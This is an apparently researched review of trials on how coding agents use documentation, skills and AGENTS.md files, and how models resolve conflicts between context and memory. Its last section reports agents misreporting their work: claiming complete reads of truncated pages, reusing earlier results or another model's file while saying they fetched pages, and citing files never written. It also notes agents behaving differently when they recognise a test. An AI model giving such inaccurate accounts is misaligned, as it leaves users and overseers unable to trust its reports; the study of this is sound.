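The index was 8 KB long, or about 2,000 tokens. It listed the names of documentation files stored in the project, and Vercel added an instruction telling the agent to prefer looking things up over relying on its training. The agent still had to open the right file to find out how a function worked. The trial therefore compares ways of making documentation available and prompting an agent to read it. It doesn't test uploading, although a local copy of the documentation for the right version has some of the advantages of an uploaded file.

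Vercel's main explanation is that, with the index, the agent no longer had to decide whether to look something up. That can't explain much of the gap between 79% and 100%, because the agent with the explicit instruction already opened the skill almost every time. The order of work also seems to have mattered. When Vercel worded the instruction as "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first, and in one task it then wrote the web page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. When told to explore the project first and then use the skill, it made both changes.

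Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but all the pass rates fit a set of 19. If there were 19, the two best set-ups differed by four tasks. The finding that an optional skill gave no benefit is also less certain than it looks. When agents opened the skill about 95% of the time, the pass rate rose by 26 points, so opening it 44% of the time might raise the rate by about 12 points. That is roughly two tasks in 19, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

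Vercel was testing its own product. It had also added tasks about functions absent from the models' training data, because it expected documentation to matter most there.

### How the gain changed with stronger models

A later set of results, Next.js's *AI Agent Evaluations*, covers 12 models on 21 tasks. In the March 17, 2026 run, the last with results for both conditions, the average pass rate was 64% without the bundled documentation and 88% with it. The table shows ten of the models.

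| Model | Without documentation | With AGENTS.md and documentation | Extra tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 52% | 86% | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 86% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 100% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 67% | 90% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% | 2 |
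| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% | 7 |

Newer models from the same company passed more tasks without documentation. OpenAI's newer models gained less from documentation because they had few failures left to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also passed more tasks without documentation than Sonnet 4.5 did, but it still gained slightly more because it passed every task with documentation. MiniMax M2.7 failed ten tasks and documentation fixed only two of them, so the gain also depends on whether a model can use what it reads.

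The gains may be somewhat overstated. According to a footnote, the AGENTS.md column shows additional tasks that passed with the documentation. If Next.js reran only the failed tasks, the column could not show whether the documentation made other tasks fail, and some of the gain would come from the second attempt.

Google found a larger effect with its own skill for the Gemini API. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes a skill containing a short guide, sample code and links to the documentation, which the model could fetch with a tool. Google reports that the skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on 117 programming requests from 28.2% to 96.6%. Schmid and McDonald counted an answer as a failure if it used one of Google's old software kits. This test catches mistakes like writing `charge` for Tarnpay 4, but a program that used the new kit wrongly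 would still pass.

A newer model needed the skill less. According to Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, a summary of a talk, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded more than 70% of the time without the skill, thanks to more recent training data and further training. It still needed the skill to reach 90%.

The latest models do very well on a similar set of tasks for Nuxt, another web framework. In December 2026, Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 100%, and GPT-6.2 Astra at 97%. Nuxt doesn't report separate results with and without documentation, so these scores can't show whether the gain has disappeared.

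According to Next.js, installing version 16.2 or later of the framework also puts a copy of that version's documentation on the programmer's computer. From version 16.3, Next.js also adds an instruction to AGENTS.md by default, under the heading "This is NOT the Next.js you know". The agent needs no link, and upgrading the framework also updates the documentation.

### Skills for a wider range of work

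*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each of 18 combinations of model and agent program ran every task three times with skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

These skills mostly explained how to do a kind of job. Li and colleagues' definition of a skill excludes documentation that only describes a tool, so the result doesn't directly measure how much a manual helps. But some of the skills supplied missing API knowledge. One task required agents to create Excel pivot tables with a Python library. They passed it 1.9% of the time without skills and 40.7% with step-by-step guidance on the library's pivot-table functions.

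Software engineering tasks gained 11.6 points, compared with 28.8 for natural science. Li and colleagues suggest that models benefit less where their training already covers the field well. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these skills prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method or replaced a better one the agent would otherwise have used.

Tasks with compact skills gained 19.0 points and those with standard-length skills gained 21.5, while those with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. But the tasks differed between these groups, which may explain part of the gap, so the comparison doesn't prove that shortening a manual would improve the answers.

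### Documentation that agents leave unopened

In SkillsBench, agents opened a relevant skill in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the model and the agent program. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in the OpenHands agent program, opened one in 54% of runs and passed 68.7% of those. The published figures imply that it passed about 34% of the runs in which it opened none, almost exactly its score when no skills were available. This fits the idea that an unopened skill adds nothing, but it isn't conclusive because agents may open skills more often on tasks they can already do.

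Li and colleagues conclude that finding the skill is usually not the main obstacle. Their agents had an easier choice than most, because each task came with skills selected for it. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, call such results an upper bound, since an agent in ordinary use has to pick the right skill from whatever is installed. They are testing that situation but have not yet published results.

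Agents may well find it harder to choose a skill from a larger collection. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports on agents that checked blockchain programs with 83 skills available. Using the same agent program, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none. In SkillsBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened a skill in 69% of runs. The number of skills may explain why its rate was lower in the audits, though the tasks and agent programs also differed.

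Agents also skip other kinds of lookup. In CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026), agents did not use the available code search whenever a bug report named specific files, until the tester required it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never searched the web in the PyTorch tests.

In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined records of 557 real programming sessions to see what agents open. In 43% of sessions, the agent neither read nor wrote any documentation in the project. In the remaining sessions, instruction files such as AGENTS.md accounted for 35.4% of documentation interactions and API references for 1.3%. The records exclude documentation that agents read on websites, so they understate how often agents consulted API references.

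The more documents a task needs, the less likely an agent is to open all of them. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs four skills and has a 60% chance of opening each one. If the chances are independent, it opens all four 13% of the time. Lee and colleagues have planned 20,400 trials to test how skill names, competing skills and the wording of a request affect these chances.

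Even if a programmer saves Tarnpay's manual in the project folder, the agent may still write `charge` without opening the manual. Naming the file in the request and asking the agent to read it should make this less likely.

### Wix's comparison of web pages and skills

In *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, Wix, which runs a platform for building websites, compared skills with documentation that agents fetched from its website. The tasks were building extensions for the platform and writing scripts that use its web APIs.

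| What the agent had | Extensions completed | API scripts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original web documentation | 67% | Not reported |
| Improved web documentation | 85% or 87% | 80% |
| Skills | 78% | 80% |

(Wix gives both figures for extensions with improved documentation. For the API scripts, agents with skills also had a tool for looking up documentation.)

Wix's writers made small improvements to the documentation. They added a missing call to a code example, made field names consistent and inserted an installation step that agents kept leaving out. The result shows that fetched pages can work at least as well as a purpose-built package when the pages are complete and the agent reads them.

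One skill's code examples left out a line that the program needed, so the agent tried several versions until one worked and used 39% more tokens than agents with the improved documentation. When a skill matched the product, however, agents used 30% to 50% fewer tokens than those reading the documentation.

The completion rates are weak evidence because Wix asked each agent to judge its own work. Wix was also testing its own documentation, and its writers made the improvements after studying the agents' failures. If those failures came from the same tasks, part of the gain came from fitting the documentation to the test. Every agent had some form of guidance, so the trial didn't measure how much documentation helps compared with none.

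### Instruction files that made little difference

Academic studies of instruction files have been much less encouraging than Vercel's trial. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. The files averaged 641 words and typically described the project's layout and the tools for working on it. Four agents attempted each task with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file.

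The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average, while files written by models lowered it by 2%. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Both kinds of file made the agents take more steps, and the model-written files raised costs by more than 20%.

The agents did follow the files. They used the Python tool `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the project's layout didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.

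In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) more directly varied how agents received such guidance. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted real programming tasks from three Python projects under three conditions.

| What the agent had | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole instruction file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

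Khatri examined the near misses and found that they were not caused by missing knowledge about the project. One task required a program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Nothing in the instruction file would have corrected this.

Guidance still changed how one agent worked. On a project whose guidance file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, Claude Code ran it 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file.

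The study tested one agent on only 15 tasks and the other on 17, so it could easily miss a real benefit. Khatri calculates that it would detect a 30-point difference only 57% of the time.

### Why the results disagree

The trials differ most in whether the supplied text contained facts the agents lacked. An agent that had never encountered `forbidden()` could learn about it from the Next.js documentation. An agent repairing a Python project could already read the project's code, and a general description of the folders added little.

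Vercel and Google chose functions and software kits that had changed after the models' training, while Gloaguen and colleagues tested Python. They note that Python is common in training data, so the models may already have known much of what the instruction files contained. They suggest testing less common languages, where the files might help more.

The trials also measured success differently. Success in Google's test depended on which software kit the code used, so one new fact could turn a failure into a success. Khatri's agents had to pass all of a project's hidden tests, so an agent with the right fact could still fail by making a mistake elsewhere. A large gain on the first measure is therefore compatible with no gain on the second.

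### No direct comparison of links and uploads

No published trial appears to have given a model the same documentation once as a link and once as an upload. *Vibe code benchmark*, a small experiment by the developer rlancemartin (2025), comes closest. Claude Code and Cursor wrote five programs with LangGraph, a library for building agents. The coding agents received either the library's full documentation, about 260,000 tokens, or a list of links with a tool for opening them.

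The agents did worst with the full documentation. Their programs had five errors, including three attempts to load modules or functions that didn't exist. The programs had three errors when the agents were given the links, one when each link had a better description, and two when the agents used a search tool that returned three passages at a time.

The apparent advantage for links came from agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 200,000-token context window was too small for the full documentation. When rlancemartin later gave the full text to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a million-token window, it scored 85% of the available points. The result shows the risk of uploading more than a model can hold, but it is little evidence about a manual of Tarnpay's size.

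Postman's *How should a coding agent get API context?* compares several ways of supplying descriptions of 22 web APIs. In some trials, a model received either the whole description or a short summary of the relevant parts in its prompt. In others, an agent searched the material with commands or read it from a local folder. With every approach, 88% to 92% of the requests in the resulting programs had the right method and address. The agents' prompts also included an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge, which may have kept them from failing to look things up, as agents did in Vercel's trial.

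Postman was testing its own tool, and used different models for different ways of supplying documentation. It also scored only the method and address of each request, so a program that left out a required parameter could get full marks. The similar scores suggest that how the model gets the information matters little once it has the information and a clear instruction to use it, but Postman did not test ordinary links.

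Everyday comparisons can't fill the gap, because a programmer who switches from a link to an upload usually changes several other things as well:

| What changes | With a link | With an upload |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of page | The front page of Tarnpay's documentation | The chapter on payments |
| Completeness | Whatever the fetch tool returns, perhaps cut short | The whole chapter |
| Version | A stored copy from last month | The copy the programmer has just saved |
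| Format | Text mixed with menus | Clean Markdown |
| Wording | "See this page" | "Use the attached manual to write the call" |

Any of these could improve the answer on its own. Vercel's two instructions show how much wording can matter even when the documentation stays the same. Two documents about the same software can also differ in what they cover. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), an automatically written guide accurately described how a program behaved but not the rule the task required the program to follow. An agent given that guide failed, as it did with no documentation.

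In a fair trial, researchers would publish a saved copy of one page at a web address and attach the same copy as a file. They would ask an identically worded question many times with each, and record the text that reached the model. They could then upload exactly what the fetch tool had returned and ask again. If those answers were as poor as the answers from the link, the cause would be the text that the tool lost. If they were better, something about the link itself, such as how the model treats fetched pages, would have to explain the difference.

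## Experiments in which the document contradicts the model's memory

In most of the trials so far, the documentation was correct, so a model that wrote the right call could have taken it from the documentation or from memory, as with Tarnpay's `currency` parameter. To tell the two apart, researchers give a model a text that contradicts what it has memorised. Research papers call this a knowledge conflict.

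### How the experiment works

Researchers first ask the model a question with no source and record its answer. They then write or edit a text to support a different answer, put it in the context and ask again. The model has used the text if it gives the new answer, and has relied on memory if it repeats its first one. Replacing `request_id` with `retry_label` in Tarnpay's manual, as suggested earlier, is a small experiment of this kind.

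Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised such results with a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model gives its original answer, and p_s is the share on which it gives the substitute answer from the text. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions out of 100, the substitute to 60 and something else to the other 20, its ratio is 20/80, or 25%. The ratio leaves out these other answers, which can be common. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the altered text gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird" instead of "Chile" or "the crazy chicken".

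*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model never knew the original answer. Later experiments therefore try to keep only questions to which the model already has a settled answer.

### Early results that seemed to clash

Longpre and colleagues replaced names, dates and numbers in short passages with others of the same kind. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

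Researchers further trained T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a passage. The version trained on general-knowledge questions rarely gave the substitute answer in the passage more than half the time, and gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The version trained on news questions gave the original up to 75% of the time.

T5 relied on memory mostly for questions it had seen in training. On those, the general-knowledge version had a memorisation ratio of 29.5%, compared with 1.5% on questions whose answers were absent from its training set. But Longpre and colleagues selected questions that the model answered correctly when given the true passage, so it may never have memorised the unfamiliar answers. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

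Training could also reduce reliance on memory. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions for a model trained with several passages per question.

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie, Zhang and colleagues suspected that swapping single words produced unconvincing text. In their example, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." when given a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and places the Washington Monument there.

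Xie and colleagues asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, to answer questions from memory and explain the background. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers discarded any question on which a model changed its answer after receiving its own explanation, since the change suggested that the model had no firm answer to begin with.

The models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, often kept their memorised answers when the passages had swapped words, but the same models mostly followed fluent passages. With two fluent contrary passages about well-defined facts, such as a film's producer, the memorisation ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, it ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for a small open model, Vicuna-7B.

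This comparison is better evidence that coherence matters than a comparison between the two papers, because the papers used models that differed in age, size and training. But the fluent passages also contained extra support for the false answer. One passage named the town of Néma as the capital of France and cited the government's official website. The models may have responded to the added evidence as well as to the smoother text.

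The examples, explanations and parameter lists in a real manual normally agree, so it resembles the fluent passages. Changing a single word makes it resemble the swapped ones. A test that changes `request_id` to `retry_label` should therefore do so throughout the manual, or the model may ignore an edit that it would have followed if the manual were consistent.

### When the context supports both answers

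Xie and colleagues also gave the models passages supporting both the memorised answer and a conflicting one. The table shows how often each model kept its memorised answer, counting only the cases where it chose one of the two.

| Passages supporting memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 63% | 75% |
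| 2 | 1 | 86% | 91% |

A single supporting passage was enough to make GPT-4 keep its own answer half the time, even against two contrary passages. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer 56.7% of the time, but only 18.8% of the time when the contrary passage was shortened to a bare statement of its answer. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

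A programmer can easily create this situation by uploading the version 4 manual to a conversation that already contains old code. Every use of `charge` in that code then supports the model's memory. If software questions work like these factual ones, it would help to remove the old code or label it as version 3, and to supply the full entry for `create_payment` instead of a one-line announcement.

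### When the task decides which source is right

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, gave GPT-5.2 and five smaller open models different tasks based on the same facts. For each question, they prepared one passage that agreed with the model's memory and two that contradicted it, one plausible and one implausible. For example, if a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder, a plausible alternative is Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party.

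Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, but they lowered scores much more when it had to answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 did not reliably follow explicit instructions about which source to use. Told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with its memory. Told to ignore the passage and use only its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

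Models were more likely to follow the passage when it explained the contradiction. With instructions to use only the passage, Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.2% on plausible contradictions, and 85.5% when the passage also explained why its answer was right. Repeating the original passage to the same length often worked as well or better, so the reasoning in the explanation may not have caused the improvement. A migration guide, which tells programmers how to move from one version to the next, may be a useful addition to the reference entry because it both explains a change and repeats it.

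Mistral-7B was the one exception to this pattern. In an additional test with differently worded instructions, it did better with contradictory passages than with agreeing ones when told to use only the passage. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the relative results as unchanged.

The same conflict can distort experiment scores, because researchers often use a model as the grader. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. A model repeated the advice, as its task required, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader whose training data covers only version 3 of Tarnpay could mark `create_payment` wrong for a similar reason.

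### Testing the three-regimes account

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tries to reconcile the earlier findings by sorting experiments into three situations. If the model receives only a contrary document, the document's quality should matter most. If the model must also weigh its own answer, for instance because it has just stated it, the result should depend on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions name the source to use, the result should depend on those instructions.

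The paper makes the original conflict between two studies look clearer than it was. It reports that 47% of answers came from memory in Longpre and colleagues' study, while 96% came from the document in Xie and colleagues'. The 96% matches only ChatGPT's result with two contrary passages. The 47% matches no overall rate that Longpre and colleagues report, and their rates varied greatly from test to test.

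Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and grouped the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The contradicting document was a single sentence that gave a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the document.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subject | Sentence alone, famous subject | After own answer, obscure subject | After own answer, famous subject | Told to use own knowledge |
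|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

(The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on famous subjects after its own answer, but in its results that figure belongs to the obscure ones.)

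The data best support the second prediction. After stating their own answers, four of the five models resisted the false sentence much more often when the subject was famous. Gemini's resistance barely changed.

The first prediction has weaker support. According to the account, fame should make little difference when the sentence appears alone, but Llama followed the sentence far less often when the subject was famous. The experiment also couldn't show whether the quality of the document matters, because every document was the same kind of blunt sentence. The best evidence on this is still Xie and colleagues' comparison of swapped and fluent text.

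It is also unclear whether the models were more resistant after they had answered because of the earlier turn in the conversation, a warning in the prompt, or both. In that condition, the prompt introduced the false sentence with the warning "New source disagrees", which did not appear when the sentence stood alone. When a single message reminded the models of their earlier answers without those words, Claude still followed the false sentence 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%.

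Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document, but GPT-5.5 followed it only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.2's lower scores in Sun and colleagues' tests show that a model does not always follow a passage, even when told to use only that passage. Those passages were longer and some were absurd, so models may follow a document every time only when its claims are short and simple.

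For many of the questions, the models also had no correct answer in memory to contradict the false sentence. With no document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. In the single-message version, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

If a programmer asks about Tarnpay, receives the answer `charge`, and then pastes the manual into the same conversation, the model is in the second situation. Pasting the manual into a new conversation instead keeps the model's earlier answer out of the context.

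### How much the wording matters

The wording of a question can matter more than any of these factors. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested how 31 open models continued short texts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". With this wording, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 never gave the memorised capital. When the question was replaced with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model gave it 95% of the time. "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge, which may explain the reversal.

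Other results partly support the earlier findings. Replacing the short false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow the context, by a median of 19 percentage points. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, though this trend was stronger in some model families than in others. Seventeen of the 31 models gave memorised answers more often for better-known countries, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not.

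However, text that doesn't support the false claim can have a similar effect. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the claim and the question, one Pythia model followed the claim 93% of the time, up from 29%. In some other model families, the same text lowered the rate by up to 39 percentage points. Some of the benefit of a longer passage may therefore come from its length or position.

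The small models often seemed to follow the context only because they had no memory that contradicted it. Several could not name the author of any book in the set.

The models received plain text to continue, without the formatting that chat products add, and could write at most ten tokens. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Claude would follow a manual. They do show that testing one phrasing of a question is not enough to judge a model's tendency.

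### Telling a model that a function is gone

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, applied the design to code. They gave small Python exercises to three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and listed the functions and operators in each solution. They then repeated each exercise with a one-sentence notice about something the model had used. Some notices said that Python had removed a function, or an operator such as `+`. Others said that an identical function whose name began with `new_` had replaced the old one.

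The models mostly kept using the old code. The table shows the share of programs that contained the old function or operator and, in the replacement test, did not contain the new one.

| Model size | Function removed | Function replaced | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 95% | 83% | 95% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 76% | 92% |
| 8 billion | 83% | 52% | 89% |

The largest model complied more often when the notice named a replacement for the removed function, but it did not produce more working programs. When the notice named no replacement, the model avoided the removed function in 17% of cases, and in 14% its program also passed the tests. When the notice named one, the model switched completely in 26% of cases, but again only 14% of the programs passed. In another 14% of cases, the program used both the old and the new function.

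On factual questions, larger models relied more on memory. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted a false statement about a country's capital 48% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model less than 1%. For the winners of Olympic events, which are less familiar facts, the rates were 100% and 77%. In code, however, the larger models followed the prompt more. A likely reason is that a model can accept a false capital by copying one word, but to avoid a function it has to write the program another way, which the smallest model may not be able to do.

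These results probably understate how well a model would follow a real manual. The notices were one sentence long, with no documentation. Some were hard to believe, since Python is very unlikely to remove an operator like `+`, and others described an imaginary language similar to Python. The old functions also still worked, so a model that ignored the notice was right about the real Python. All three models are also much smaller than those behind current chat products.

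### Real updates with and without documentation

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o mini, on 270 real updates to popular Python libraries such as NumPy and SciPy. The models' training data ended in 2023. The libraries' developers had removed or advised against a function and recommended another in 45 cases, altered a function in 128, and added a new one in 97.

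Each model had to write a short example of the updated function. It received a brief notice of the change, either alone or with the official documentation. In a further condition, it also had to reason about the change before writing the code and check the code afterwards. Ashik and colleagues counted how many examples adopted at least part of the change, then ran those examples with the right version of the library.

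| What the model had | Examples that adopted the change | Adopting examples that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 75% | 43% |
| Notice and documentation | 93% | 66% |
| Notice, documentation and instructions to reason and check | 95% | 74% |

Documentation made the largest difference for models on which the notice alone had little effect. CodeLlama-13B used the recommended replacement for 7 of the 45 removed or discouraged functions when it had the notice alone, and for 40 when it also had the documentation. GPT-4o mini, the strongest model overall, produced running examples for 153 of the 270 updates with the notice and 195 with the documentation.

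Altered functions were the hardest for the models. Even with documentation, only 58% of the examples that adopted such a change ran, compared with 77% for recommended replacements. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict more strongly with the model's memory. Tarnpay's `charge` would be an altered function if version 4 had kept the name and only added `request_id`. For altered functions, GPT-4o mini produced slightly fewer running examples with the documentation than with the notice alone (87 versus 94).

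Once the models had documentation and checked their work, they rarely failed by simply using the old function. Of 2,970 answers, 195 did not adopt the change at all, and about 32 of those (roughly 1% of all answers) used only the old function. Wrong parameters were much more common. Some of those may also have come from memory, so 1% is a minimum for errors caused by memory.

The study is an imperfect test of conflict between a document and a model's memory. Ashik and colleagues did not record what each model wrote without a source, so they cannot show that it had memorised the old version, and a new function has no old version to memorise. The prompt also drew attention to the change, which a programmer's ordinary request may not do. An example that runs without an error may still give the wrong result.

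Current models probably follow documentation more reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every task in the Next.js trial when it had the documentation, but the trial did not record which outdated calls it would have written without it. The conflict experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 used questions about general facts, so they are only indirect evidence about software.

### When a model should distrust the document

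A model that always followed its context would copy every error in it. Longpre and colleagues tested whether models do this by using nonsensical substitutions, such as a passage in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven. When they replaced a number or date with a name, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They note that there is good reason to distrust such a passage. Xie and colleagues warn that models that readily accept fluent text are also easy to mislead, for example through a tool that an attacker controls.

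For software, the right choice depends mainly on which version the text describes.

| Text in the context | Installed version | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 manual | 4 | Follow the manual, even if the model remembers `charge` |
| Version 3 manual | 4 | Point out the mismatch and ask for the right manual |
| Version 3 manual | 3 | Follow the manual, even if a newer model remembers `create_payment` |
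| Version 4 manual with a misspelled parameter | 4 | Point out the likely misprint and check it against the library |

Familiarity is a poor reason for a model to doubt software documentation, because even a popular function can change in the next release. The model is then most familiar with the old call and most likely to use it despite the updated manual. Familiarity is a better guide to facts that don't change, such as the director of a famous film. If that name appears thousands of times in the training data, the model has good grounds to reject a sentence that gives another. For software, version numbers, dates and contradictions within the text are better reasons for doubt.

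A model can report the disagreement when it can't determine which source is right. Sun and colleagues tested this by supplying one passage that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it, and asking for an answer that reflected both. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible.

Instructions can make a model rely too much or too little on a document. "Use only the attached manual" makes it more likely to write `create_payment`, but also to copy a misprint. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, as a possible defence against false documents, and notes that nobody has tested this against deliberate attacks. For a recently changed library, that instruction could lead the model to write `charge` again. A programmer could instead state the installed version and ask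 the model to follow the manual for that version and mention anything that looks inconsistent.

A programmer or coding agent can also test an answer about software by running the call, a check that isn't available for most factual questions. Version 4 of Tarnpay will reject `charge` and any misspelled parameter, even if they appear in the manual, but it won't detect an amount in the wrong unit.

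## Evidence on whether a model used its source

Running a call shows whether it works with the installed version, but not whether the model took it from the manual. Asking the model would seem to be the simplest way to find out.

### What models report about their own reading

In Agent Ecosystem Testing, testers asked Claude to describe pages it had fetched. Claude described the text more accurately than it estimated its length. For one page, its estimate was little more than half the length measured by a script. But when the testers limited a fetch to 5,000 tokens, Claude correctly reported that the text stopped in the middle of a web address, before the tutorial began. Developers using the Claude API can check such a report because the API response includes the text the fetch tool returned.

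Cursor shows users no such record, so the testers had it save pages to files. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Cursor-interpreted vs Raw* compares these files with the agent's descriptions of the pages. One saved page stopped at the 14th of 252 references, but the agent had described a "complete reference section". Another stopped in the middle of a word, about 28 KB into a 30 KB page, and the agent reported that all the sections on syntax were present. That may have been true, since the missing text seems to have been mostly the page's footer, but the agent did not indicate that the page was incomplete.

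The descriptions and the saved files came from separate runs. Comparing them is still reasonable because repeated saves of the same page were identical, but not every description was independent. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Friction* describes a run in which Cursor's agent found the results of an earlier test on the computer and reported those instead of fetching the page. The agent also listed `@Web` as a tool it had used. The testers had mistaken `@Web`, which only attaches a page to a message, for a command that fetches pages, and the agent never corrected them.

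Agents may also fail to mention that a page was nearly empty. In *Continuing without info from webpage*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that the agent had carried on after a fetch returned almost nothing. A reply explained that the page needed JavaScript, but called the agent's failure to report the problem "the real bug".

The testers asked agents in Windsurf to do a harder task: fetch a page and save it exactly as received. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Cascade-Interpreted and Explicit vs Raw* reports that in 20 of 66 runs, agents said they had read every section, and that 17 of those 20 runs produced a valid file. The project concludes that most agents' claims did not hold up, which is much harsher than these figures suggest.

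However, a valid file does not always show that the model read the page. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Friction Note* describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 reported reading a page section by section but never called the tool that opens sections. Its file was identical to one that another model, GLM-5.1, had saved earlier in the session, so Gemini had probably reused it. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Cascade’s Web Search Behavior, Raw* lists other runs in which agents gave the size and location of files they had never written.

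A failed copy doesn't prove that an agent read badly, either. Several agents opened every section and then hit errors in the commands they used to write the file. An agent that failed this way could still answer a question about the page correctly.

A model can describe the text in its context, but it may not be able to tell that other text exists unless the tool adds a notice. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Cascade’s Web Search Behavior, Cascade-interpreted* describes a page that Windsurf had divided into 33 sections. Agents that opened three sections reported nothing missing, while agents that opened all 33 found notices that the tool had hidden text in four places.

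Dachary Carey argues that models tend to agree that they have met whatever standard they are shown (article excerpted in skybrian-links, *Designing an agent reading test*, 2026). Carey's test therefore relies mainly on canary tokens, distinctive strings planted in the test pages. The agent reports the strings it found, and a scoring form compares them with the full list. Carey also warns that agents work harder when they recognise a test. The Windsurf agents likewise opened more sections when they had to save the page, so asking an agent for proof that it read a source may make it read better.

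If a programmer asks a model whether it read the whole Tarnpay manual, a "yes" is weak evidence that it did. A "no" is more useful, because a model that reports an error or says the text was cut off has usually received some sign of the problem.

### Citations attached after the fact

A citation can support an answer that the model wrote from memory, as in the Berlin example. Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalisation" for answering first and then looking for a matching passage to cite, and they designed an experiment to detect it.

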